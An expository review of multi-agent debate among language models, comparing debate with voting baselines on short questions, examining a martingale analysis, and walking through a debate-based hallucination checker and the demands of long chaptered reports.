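# Multi-agent debate on short factual claims and on long, chaptered documents

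## What multi-agent debate is, and what a long report demands

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds. A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers took up the procedure in 2023, hoping to reduce wrong answers without retraining the model. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies, most of them on general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where a right answer is easy to recognise. It is not obvious that what helps with such problems also helps with a long report.

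### Agents and rounds

In multi-agent debate, an agent is one running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Three agents may well be the same model run three times. Motger and colleagues use a wider definition, in which an agent also plans, remembers and uses tools, but a debate needs little of that. The agents' memory is usually just the earlier messages, which the program running the debate pastes into each agent's next prompt.

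*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the procedure its basic form. Each agent first answers alone. Then each agent receives the other agents' answers and is asked to update its own, and this step repeats. A round is one pass in which every agent answers or revises once. The paper's example asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 1, the first agent makes an algebra error and gets 225, while the second works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets the correct total, 595. In round 2, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. The second agent stays at 595. In round 3, the first agent drops its own calculation and adopts 595.

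The field has no generally accepted definition of debate. Motger and colleagues use a working definition in which at least two agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single agent that criticises its own draft, an agent that sends comments to another and gets no reply, and a team in which each agent does a separate part of the job and hands it on. The last exclusion matters for long documents because a system that assigns each chapter to a different agent divides the work but need not involve any debate.

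### Agreement or a judge

The treasure-chest exchange is a consensus debate, in which the agents try to agree and the program takes their shared answer, or the majority answer if they still disagree. In a judged debate, the agents defend opposed answers and a separate judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018) proposed this arrangement as a way for people to oversee AI systems. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the two debaters and the judge are all language models. One of its questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, but dividing one circumference by the other gives three, which leaves out the extra turn the circle makes by travelling around the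 larger one. The agent on the negative side, which is instructed to disagree, points out the extra turn, and the judge settles on four. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If it has not done so by the round limit, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted, 52 percent leave the decision to the group and 39 percent to a judge. This choice affects the agents' incentives, which Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) model as payoffs in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* A debater before a judge gains from a higher probability that the judge adopts its side, while agents in a consensus debate share a payoff, the probability that their answers match. These are idealisations, since in practice the prompt sets the agent's goal. Neither payoff directly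 includes whether the answer is true. They can favour true answers only indirectly, if sound arguments are easier to defend before a judge or more likely to persuade a peer, and whether this happens depends on the model and the task.

### Producing an answer and checking a text

Agents can debate to produce a new answer to a question or to judge a finished text, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, makes a related distinction between debate that generates answers and debate that helps a judge assess them. The error-detection task that Chen and colleagues study is a clear case of judging a finished text, because the agents argue over whether another model's response contains a mistake.

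This distinction is independent of the one between consensus and judgment. Two agents checking a paragraph can try to agree on whether it is sound, or one can attack it and the other defend it before a judge. For long documents, though, producing is considerably harder than checking. Agents that produce a report by debate have to keep track of thousands of words through every round and revise them without making them worse. Agents that check a report may have to read just as much, but their answer can be as short as "supported" or "not supported". Success on short questions is therefore some reason to expect that debate could help check a single claim in a report, but a much weaker reason to expect that it could help write the report.

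### The voting baseline

Suppose that three agents debate for three rounds and get more questions right than one agent that answers once. Perhaps the discussion helped. But the debaters also produced nine answers to the lone agent's one, and repeated attempts can improve accuracy with no discussion at all. The simplest way to use them is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known version. They sample one model repeatedly on the same question, let each sample reason in its own way, discard the reasoning, and keep the most frequent final answer. Formally, from the answers a₁, …, aₘ they choose the answer a that maximises

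Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The method rests on a hypothesis about errors, namely that correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same place while mistaken ones scatter.

In a voting baseline, agents answer the same question independently and the majority answer is chosen. *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a debate with zero rounds of exchange. The effect of the exchange is therefore the difference between a vote taken on the agents' first answers and a vote taken after they debate. In a hypothetical example, a single agent gets 70 questions out of 100 right, the first vote gets 76, and the vote after debate gets 77. The debate scores seven points higher than the single agent, but six of those points come from voting alone.

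The comparison has to be at equal cost, and the cost of a debate is larger than it looks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works it out in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. K agents over T rounds make about K × T calls to the model. From the second round on, each agent must also read the K − 1 messages that its peers wrote in the round before. If r is the share of the answer in the total length of prompt and answer, one debate costs as many tokens as

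KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. With three agents, three rounds, a prompt of 200 tokens and answers of 300, r is 0.6 and the formula gives 16.2. So a debate with nine answers in it costs as much as sixteen separate attempts. If the agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, their own included, the figure rises to about 25. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) sets three agents over three rounds against nine voted samples. That design equalises the number of answers and still leaves the debate with the larger reading bill.

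It is hard to give a debate and a vote exactly equal compute, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that one can do without it. If a vote does at least as well as the debate with no more compute, the discussion has shown no gain over what the agents could have done separately. A gain can be credited to the discussion only if the vote used at least as much compute and still did worse. Even then, the debate has beaten only that vote, and there may be a better way to use the same compute without discussion.

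None of this carries over directly to reports. Voting requires answers that can match, and Wang and colleagues say their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. Two drafts of a report will never match word for word. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with a baseline in which one further call reads and merges several independent drafts, using the same total number of tokens as the debate. Unlike a vote, this baseline involves some communication, because the merging call pools the drafts. But it leaves out the back-and-forth, so the comparison tests whether that part of debate is worth the tokens it uses.

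### What a report has to get right

A short-form answer is a word, a number or a sentence, such as "595 gems", that someone can mark right or wrong as a whole. A chaptered report runs to several thousand words, and its chapters depend on one another. Deep research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and cite what they find, increasingly write these reports. According to *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), such an agent, unlike a question-answering system, must decide which directions deserve investigation, what evidence to gather, and which related matters to pursue further.

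A long report can also go wrong in many more places than a short claim. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) found an average of 48 to 63 factual claims per memo, depending on the system that wrote it, in memos with a target length of 900 to 1,200 words. A report five times as long would hold roughly 240 to 315 claims at the same density. It also needs to keep to an overall position and cover its subject, and counting claims doesn't measure either.

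A small invented example shows how these demands come apart. A city commissions a report on its water supply, in three chapters.

- Chapter 1, on demand: "By 2050 the city expects to need another 40 million litres a day. A dam on the Arn would supply 45 million in an average year, more than any other single project. Judged by volume, the dam is the project to choose."
- Chapter 2, on the network: "The city takes its water from the Arn and from two wellfields. Its pipes lose 60 million litres a day."
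- Chapter 3, on cost: "Repairing leaks and fitting meters would together free 42 million litres a day. They would do so at a third of the dam's cost per litre. Judged by cost, the dam is the project to reject."

The usual way to check such a text is to break it into atomic claims, short self-contained statements of one fact each. The sentence about the dam's yield contains two, the 45 million litres and the comparison with other projects. *FactReasoner* (2025) also requires each claim to stand alone, with names in place of pronouns, so "they would do so" has to become "repairing leaks and fitting meters would free water". The water report contains ten atomic claims by this count, but another reader might find eleven or twelve, since "atomic" has no rigorous definition. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from about 20 to about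 33 depending on how the text was split, so the percentage of correct claims can also vary with the method.

Precision is the share of accepted items that are right. If all ten claims in the water report are true, the report's precision is 100 percent. Recall is the share of right items that were accepted or included. A checker that passes eight of the ten claims and wrongly rejects two has perfect precision and a recall of 80 percent. That recall counts only claims already in the report. For a whole report, recall has to be measured against all the facts or topics the report ought to contain, and the share it does contain is its coverage. Suppose the city's engineers list fourteen facts that a council would need, the ten in the report and four about drought, such as the flow of the Arn in its driest year. The report's coverage is then ten out of fourteen, or 71 percent. Checking the report's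 sentences could not have revealed this gap, because factuality checks "cannot penalize omitted knowledge", as Huang and colleagues put it.

Coverage is harder to measure than precision because someone must first decide what belongs in the document. An established genre may have a template. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), for example, grades equity research against the sections such reports normally have, including valuation and risk. For an open question, deciding what to include is a matter of judgment. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues against flat checklists because some questions have many acceptable facts but require none in particular, while for others the order of the facts matters. Some omissions also matter more than others, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by relevance and salience. In a report on a city's water supply, leaving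 out drought is a much more serious omission than leaving out the year the city dug its first well.

The other failure concerns stance, the position that an agent or a text takes on a question. Stance consistency means keeping the same position across rounds and chapters unless new evidence justifies a change. Chapter 1 recommends the dam and chapter 3 argues against it, but no new evidence about the dam explains the change. *TVIR* (2026) defines a contradiction as statements that cannot all be true at once, with nothing in the report to resolve the conflict. The chapters would meet this definition if they simply said "build it" and "do not build it". As written, they do not, because the dam can be the best project by volume and the worst by cost. The report does not state whether volume or cost should decide, so a council that reads all three chapters still does not know what the report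 advises.

Every sentence in the water report can therefore be true while the report has both failures. The report can also mislead readers. Someone who stops after chapter 1 will probably conclude that the dam secures the supply, although the 45 million litres are for an average year and a dry one may bring far less. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) reserves the word "misleading" for factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported. The two failures are also connected, because the missing topic may decide between chapter 1 and chapter 3. The reservoir might be worth three times the price per litre if it carries the city through a dry summer, but not if it runs empty in the second month.

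Debate works by changing agents' positions, which causes more trouble in a long report than in a short answer. When the agent moved from 225 gems to 560 and then to 595, nobody needed its earlier answers once it had given the final one. But suppose two agents draft the water report together and argue about the dam as they go, and the one in favour concedes after chapter 1 is finished. Chapter 3 will reflect the new agreement and chapter 1 the old one, so the report will contradict itself unless the system checks for such conflicts. Some systems do. The instructions in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), which describes a system that writes chapter by chapter, include a check for contradictions with completed chapters and a final reading of the assembled report for logical consistency.

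## How debate answers short questions, and how much voting explains

The first results for debate on short questions looked strong in 2023. Most of the advantage over a single model disappeared when later teams gave that model a better prompt or let several copies of it vote. Newer designs have recovered some of the advantage. They change which models debate, how much weight each answer gets, or which questions go to debate.

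### The original procedure and its results

Du and colleagues used the procedure from the treasure-chest example for all their tasks. The agents answered independently, exchanged answers and revised their own, and the final answer was the one they shared or the one most of them gave. They usually agreed within a few rounds, although nothing guarantees agreement. Debates ran longer and ended in better answers when the revision prompt presented the other replies merely as advice than when it told agents to base their new answer on what the others thought.

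The experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three agents and two rounds. On 100 sums of the form 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, a single agent got 67 percent right, a majority vote 69 percent and debate 82 percent. On 100 school word problems from the standard GSM8K test set, the scores were 77, 81 and 85 percent in the same order. Debate's lead over the vote on the word problems could easily be chance, because with 100 questions each score has a standard error of about four points. The vote also used fewer tokens, since it counted only three answers, while two rounds among three agents use as many tokens as six to twelve independent answers by the formula given earlier. The arithmetic gain is too large to put down to chance and remains the best early evidence that the exchange itself can help, although a vote among nine or ten answers might have closed some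 of the gap.

The factual tests had no voting baseline. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, debate raised accuracy from 64 to 71 percent. Du and colleagues left out the vote because individual responses were "not easily comparable". That is a fair reason for free-text answers, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to count.

The biography test in Du and colleagues' paper did use free text, and it is the closest the paper comes to testing a document. Agents wrote bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, and debate raised the score from 66 to 74 percent. ChatGPT marked each biography against a list of facts from Wikipedia, judging whether the biography was consistent with each one (yes, no or uncertain). An invented statement about something not on the list therefore doesn't lower the score, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.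 An omission may not lower it either, because the score ignored uncertain answers, and ChatGPT will probably answer "uncertain" if a biography doesn't mention a prize.

This matters because the agents tended to drop facts they disagreed on. Suppose a first draft gets seven listed facts right and three wrong, scoring 70 percent. If the debate removes two of the wrong facts and one of the right ones, the score rises to 86 percent, even though the biography has lost a true fact. The test is decent evidence that debate removes errors from short texts, but it doesn't measure whether the texts still cover their subject.

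### Debate against better baselines

A single agent does much better on many questions when prompted to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared this technique with five debate methods, including the original one, on nine benchmarks and four models. The debate methods made about six model calls per question, and the chain-of-thought agent made one. Each debate method did significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in at most 20 percent of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark.

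The scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, help to explain why earlier studies were so much more favourable to debate. On MMLU, the original debate procedure scored 74.7 percent, about nine points above an agent that answered directly (65.3 percent) but six points below a chain-of-thought agent (80.7 percent). Like the earlier studies, Zhang and colleagues found that debate usually beat an agent that answered directly.

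Debate did better than the alternatives on some benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original debate procedure beat chain-of-thought prompting and narrowly beat a vote, by 75.4 to 74.0 percent. Voting had the best score on five of the seven benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could use it. They ran no vote on the two programming benchmarks, because two correct programs can differ in every line. On one of those, a debate method that assigns roles to suit the task reached 86 percent, against 78 percent for chain-of-thought prompting.

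*Debate or Vote* isolates the effect of debate more directly by comparing five agents' votes before and after they debate, on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent scored 72.1 percent on average, the best debate design 73.8 percent, and a vote without debate 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the averages were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent.

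Arithmetic accounts for the whole gap between voting and debate in Qwen's average. The vote scored 99 percent on that benchmark and the best debate design 76 percent, while on the other six taken together both scored about 73 percent. With Llama, the vote led on six of the seven. In 2023, arithmetic was where debate most clearly beat a vote, so a result on one model is a poor guide to the next. Longer debates lowered Qwen's average in the same design from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 percent after five, which is below a single agent's average. On a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, the best debates came within half a point of the vote on both benchmarks tested but did not beat it.

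### Why an exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* also offers a mathematical explanation. It represents an agent's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights and then draws an answer from them, which gives the same probabilities on average.) In each round, the agent reads the whole group's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

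Let S be an agent's total weight, p the share of it on the correct answer, n the number of answers the agent reads, and C the number of those that are correct. After the exchange, the agent's belief in the correct answer is

p′ = (Sp + C) / (S + n).

Now assume that the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief p as the agent itself. Then C is np on average, and the expected value of p′ is

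(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

An agent's expected belief after the exchange is the same as its belief before it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates the moves cancel out.

Take three agents and a question with two possible answers. Each agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After one exchange, there are four possible results:

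| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the same as before the debate. A majority vote on the agents' first answers does better, since at least two of the three are right with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the probability drops slightly to 0.642, because they have all read the same three answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

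The theorem is about each agent's belief, not the group's vote. If each agent in the example starts at 0.4 instead of 0.6, debate raises the probability of a correct vote from 0.352 to 0.358. So even in this model, debate can help a group slightly on questions it would usually get wrong.

*Debate or Vote* also proves that if agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, the chance that a vote picks it approaches certainty as the group grows. The basic guarantee needs a large group, more than 50 agents in the example above, but the paper derives a sharper version for small groups.

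The martingale argument relies on assumptions that may not hold. One is that an agent's belief matches the average belief around it. This is true when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when the agents differ or when each reads only some of the others. A more doubtful assumption is that every answer adds the same weight, whatever argument comes with it. This leaves out the main benefit debate is supposed to have, which is that good arguments persuade more than bad ones. In the example, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.663 if right answers add two units of weight and wrong ones add one, and falls to 0.535 if those weights are swapped.

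The theorem therefore can't settle whether debate helps. That depends on whether right answers persuade more than wrong ones, which is an empirical question. *Debate or Vote* found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as it would if right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive. But Du and colleagues report debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. The counting model allows this only by luck, because a right answer that nobody has given gains no weight. Some agents, then, do benefit from the reasoning they read.

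### When agents give up right answers

Wrong answers can also be more persuasive than right ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions from each benchmark and repeating the test five times. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU it lowered the accuracy of seven. The largest drop was from 40 to 28 percent, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved, by up to 4.4 points. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but every group did worse on CommonsenseQA after debate.

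Wynn and colleagues also found that, among individual agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so the average agent did not improve. Some imbalance is expected when most answers start out right. If 80 are right and 20 are wrong, four times as many can get worse as can get better. But average accuracy rises only if corrections outnumber losses, whatever the starting point.

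An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is a serious weakness, because when only one of three agents is right, voting fails but debate could still reach the right answer. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

### Mixed models, confidence and selective debate

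These negative results mostly concern one style of debate. In the studies up to July 2025 that Motger and colleagues collected, the usual design was a fixed group in which every agent reads every other agent's messages word for word, remembers only the current debate, and votes at the end. They concluded that researchers had adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. The design is also close to the setting where the martingale theorem applies most directly. People who still see promise in debate have mainly responded by changing the design.

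One change is to let different models debate, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots that a second model may not have. Du and colleagues tried this on only 20 school problems, with ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick a model at random from a varied pool for every reply, all five of their debate methods improved.

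However, the gain over a good baseline can be small. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, had Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-70B debate each other on six benchmarks. The mixed debate averaged 79.7 percent, against 79.0 percent for the better of the two models debating copies of itself and 78.1 percent for the better model voting with itself. Some of that lead may come from pooling two models, which a vote across both could also do. The same-model debate also used more than four times as many tokens as the same-model vote, for a gain of less than a point.

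Mixing models also brings in weak agents. In the tests by Wynn and colleagues, a group with one copy of each of the three models gained 5.6 points on MMLU from debating, more than any other group, but it still ended at 63 percent, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested newer models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on logic puzzles, varying one feature at a time. The agents had to work out which characters always lie, which always tell the truth and which may do either. The strength of the individual models and the diversity of the group mattered most. Diversity seems worth having among agents that are all fairly good at the task.

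Another proposal is to give some answers more weight than others. In the worked example, giving right answers double weight raised the expected belief in the right answer to 0.663. Nobody knows in advance which answers are right, but an agent's confidence might serve as a stand-in. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that if more confident answers are more often right, and agents weight them accordingly, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. This condition is hard to meet because language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents to give confidence scores that match their accuracy, and to use other agents' scores when revising. To start each debate with more varied answers, they also sampled ten and kept the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, this sampling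 raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with a right answer from 79 to 91 percent.

Together, the two changes beat the vote on most benchmarks, by widely varying margins. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 84.7 percent with ordinary debate, 90.8 percent with a vote and 93.2 percent with the new method. The new method's lead over the vote was half a point on MMLU as a whole but much larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Llama 3.1-8B scored 29.0 percent with a vote and 35.2 percent with the new method. These comparisons somewhat favor the new method because it had additional training and drew on ten first answers, while the vote used five.

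Wu and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's confidence made little difference. The two findings are compatible, because Wu's agents reported confidence scores without being trained to produce or use them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) takes a related approach, training agents to criticise the debate they have just read. If the criticism favours the truth more often than not, it too raises the expected belief in the correct answer.

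The remaining proposal is to use debate only when the model is unsure of its first answer. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) consider the martingale theorem alongside a result by Hu and colleagues (2025), who proved that under certain conditions debate can beat the first vote if at least one agent starts with a right answer. On this view, debate doesn't help on many questions and should be used only for the rest. In their system, one agent answers first, and the program checks how much probability the model gave to each word of its answer. If the model was confident, the program keeps the answer. If it was unsure, a second agent challenges the answer and the first agent revises it. More agents join only while the model remains unsure.

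On 500 problems from MATH, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0 percent as a single agent, 74.8 percent with ordinary debate, 86.4 percent with a vote among seven answers and 87.2 percent with selective debate. Selective debate used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0 and 74.2 percent. So far, selective debate's saving in tokens is much clearer than any gain in accuracy over a vote.

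In Liu and colleagues' system, two different models answer the question, and the system stops if their answers match. If the answers differ, the models debate until they agree or the program detects a stalemate, where they keep swapping answers or neither changes its answer. After a stalemate, the question goes to a wider vote that includes new agents. On GPQA, this system scored 54.0 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the mixed debate that ran on every question.

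Any such filter will miss errors that look like good answers. When the two models in *HCP-MAD* agreed at once, they were right more than 75 percent of the time, which leaves room for many shared mistakes that are never debated. *iMAD* (2025), which trains a classifier to look for signs of hesitation in the first answer, used 68 percent fewer tokens than full debate on a set of medical exam questions and was also more accurate. On MMLU, however, debating every question did slightly better. Many MMLU questions are short and factual, and the wrong answers to them often sounded fluent and confident, so the classifier did not send them to debate. This is a problem for fact-checking, where the main task is to catch confident false statements.

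### Why short questions suit debate

All of these methods rely on short questions having a single correct answer. If one agent says 560 gems and another says 595, at least one of them is wrong, so a disagreement is a reliable sign of an error. Wu and colleagues chose logic puzzles partly because each puzzle has one solution. Summaries and reports can be good in many different ways. Two drafts of a report may differ because one begins with cost and the other with drought, and neither has to be mistaken.

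Comparing short answers also takes very little computation. The program in *HCP-MAD* only has to test whether two answers are the same, and it uses the same test to detect when the agents are swapping answers or stuck. The debate can stop once the answers match. Without that test, the agents cannot vote, and "agreement" needs a new definition. When *Debate or Vote* tried debate on summaries of news articles, it could not take a vote and had to report the best agent's score in each round. The summaries' overlap in wording with a reference text barely changed over three rounds.

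*Debate or Vote* suggests that for open-ended text a program could measure agreement by similarity of meaning. That might work for a short explanation, but it would be risky for the water report, because two drafts could share nearly every sentence and still give the council opposite advice about the dam.

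## Checking single claims by debate: Sun et al. (2024)

Claim checking is a natural use of debate because an atomic claim, unlike a draft of a report, is normally either true or false. In *Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built a checker for hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a language model that are false or lack support. The checker splits a response into claims and has agents debate each one against evidence.

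### From a response to a verdict

The first steps come from *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT extracts atomic claims of at most 15 words each from the response and writes two search queries for each claim. The program runs the queries on Google and collects snippets from the results, ten in Sun and colleagues' version. FacTool then makes one more call, in which the model reasons about whether the snippets support the claim. If any claim fails, the whole response counts as non-factual.

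Sun and colleagues replaced that last call with a debate because they had seen checkers reach wrong verdicts despite having good evidence. For example, FacTool, running on ChatGPT, rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie is an American invention. Its stated reason was that a Japanese man had created the cookie in San Francisco.

An initial agent gives a verdict on the claim, and three more agents then respond in turn. The Trust agent is prompted to accept the previous opinion as far as possible and build on it, while the Skeptic is prompted to doubt the previous opinion as far as possible. The Leader reads both and draws its own conclusion. Each of the three returns a written opinion, a verdict, and a grade for the severity of the error, from 0 (none) to 5 (entirely made up). The verdict must be true or false, even when the evidence is inconclusive.

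The previous verdict decides who speaks first:

- After "true", the order is Skeptic, Trust, Leader.
- After "false", the order is Trust, Skeptic, Leader.

If S₁ is the Trust-first order, S₂ the Skeptic-first order and R the previous verdict, the rule is

Pr(S₂ | R = true) = 1 and Pr(S₁ | R = false) = 1.

The paper's title refers to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Both probabilities are 1, however, so the rule is a simple switch. It is meant to send an accepted claim straight to an objector. When the last round rejected the claim, the Trust agent first strengthens the case against it, and the Skeptic then attacks that case. Because the Skeptic doubts the previous opinion rather than the claim itself, it may in effect be defending the claim here.

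The debate stops when all three agents in a round give the same verdict, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. In the main experiments it also had to run for at least two rounds, so each claim took at least seven model calls (one for the initial agent and three per round), compared with one for FacTool's verification.

### One claim, step by step

Sun and colleagues give a full transcript for the question of which of two large dog breeds, the Landseer or the English Mastiff, has a limited range of colours. The answer under test is that the Landseer does, while the Mastiff has a wider range. This sample comes with its own evidence, so the system skips extraction and search and debates the question and answer together. According to the evidence, the Mastiff has "a limited range of colours". The evidence gives no colour range for the Landseer, only the remark that people also use the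 name for a white and black Newfoundland.

1. The initial agent mentions the Mastiff's limited range and, oddly, concludes that this agrees with the answer. Its verdict is true, with severity 0.
2. Because the verdict was "true", the Skeptic speaks first. It points out that the evidence contradicts the half about the Mastiff and doesn't settle the half about the Landseer. Its verdict is false, with severity 4.
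3. The Trust agent defends the half about the Landseer as a fair inference from the black and white coat, but accepts the objection about the Mastiff. Its verdict is also false, with severity 4.
4. The Leader weighs both opinions and agrees: false, severity 4.

All three agents now agree, so the debate can end. If at least two rounds were required, it would continue, and the Trust agent would go first because the verdict was "false".

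The agents in this transcript ran on GPT-4. When Sun and colleagues repeated the debate with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), the Skeptic pointed out only the missing evidence about the Landseer. The Trust agent then wrote that the Mastiff's limited range was evidence that it had a wider one, and the Leader repeated this almost word for word. None of the three pointed out the contradiction. This matters for the results below because those experiments used ChatGPT.

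### The FacTool test in counts

The main test used 233 claims that Chern and colleagues had extracted from 50 ChatGPT responses to real-world questions. They had labelled 177 of the claims true and 56 false. Sun and colleagues report percentages, which can be converted to counts using these totals. A recall of 80.79 percent means that the debate accepted 143 of the 177 true claims. A precision of 88.82 percent means that it accepted 161 claims in total, so it accepted 18 false claims and rejected the other 38.

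The table gives the same reconstruction for the other methods, with a row for a checker that accepts every claim. In zero-shot self-check, the model judges a claim without any evidence or worked examples.

| Method | True claims accepted (of 177) | False claims caught (of 56) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 177 | 0 | 75.97% |
| Zero-shot self-check, ChatGPT | 160 | 16 | 75.54% |
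| FacTool, ChatGPT | 130 | 43 | 74.25% |
| Debate, ChatGPT | 143 | 38 | 77.68% |
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 151 | 45 | 84.12% |

Debate judged eight more claims correctly than FacTool did on the same model. It accepted 13 more true claims but caught five fewer false ones, which is a mixed result for a system meant to detect hallucinations. A reader who mainly wants to catch errors would do better with FacTool. Debate also judged only four more claims correctly than a checker that accepts every claim would.

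Zero-shot self-check had a slightly higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than debate, 84.88 against 84.62, although it accepted 40 of the 56 false claims. F1 is a poor measure here because it is calculated with true claims as the positive class, which favours lenient checkers. A checker that accepted every claim would score 86.3.

Debate judged 36 of the 50 whole responses correctly (72 percent), and FacTool judged 32 correctly (64 percent). Debate passed two more of the 23 factual responses and caught two more of the 27 flawed ones. It could catch more flawed responses while catching fewer false claims because a response fails if any of its claims is rejected, even if that claim is true. A gap of four responses is weak evidence that debate is better. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those four, two equally good methods would split four to nothing, in one direction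 or the other, one time in eight.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The FacTool scores match those in Chern and colleagues' own paper to the second decimal, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them instead of running FacTool again, and the ChatGPT version and the search results may have differed. Sun and colleagues also include no voting baseline, although the same seven calls per claim could have produced seven independent verdicts to vote on. Finally, a better model helped more than debate did, since moving FacTool from ChatGPT to GPT-4 gained 23 claims, nearly three times debate's lead.

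### Answers, summaries and dialogue

Sun and colleagues also tested 150 question-answering samples, 50 summaries and 150 dialogue replies from HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated texts. They joined each short answer to its question and submitted it to the debate without splitting it. ChatGPT removed personal opinions from the dialogue replies before extracting claims. For each claim in a summary, the program picked the ten most similar sentences from the source document as evidence, so no agent read the whole document.

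Debate was again the most accurate method on all three, by small margins. It judged 106 of the 150 answers correctly, compared with 101 for FacTool. On summaries the counts were 35 and 32 of 50, and on dialogue they were 114 and 112 of 150.

The kinds of error differ by task. On answers, debate was stricter than FacTool, catching 44 of 75 hallucinations to FacTool's 36 and accepting 62 of 75 correct answers to FacTool's 65. It was also stricter on dialogue. (The paper lists 80 correct and 70 hallucinated replies, but its percentages are correct only if those numbers are swapped.) Sun and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct answers to their transition rule, which sends accepted claims to the Skeptic. But on summaries, as on the FacTool claims, debate accepted more correct items than FacTool did, so the rule doesn't make the system stricter on every task.

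A separate test on 80 HaluEval questions compared four transition rules. The chosen rule got 56 right. Always using the Trust-first order got 55, sending accepted claims to the Trust agent first got 54, and always using the Skeptic-first order got 52. These differences are far too small to show that the switching helps.

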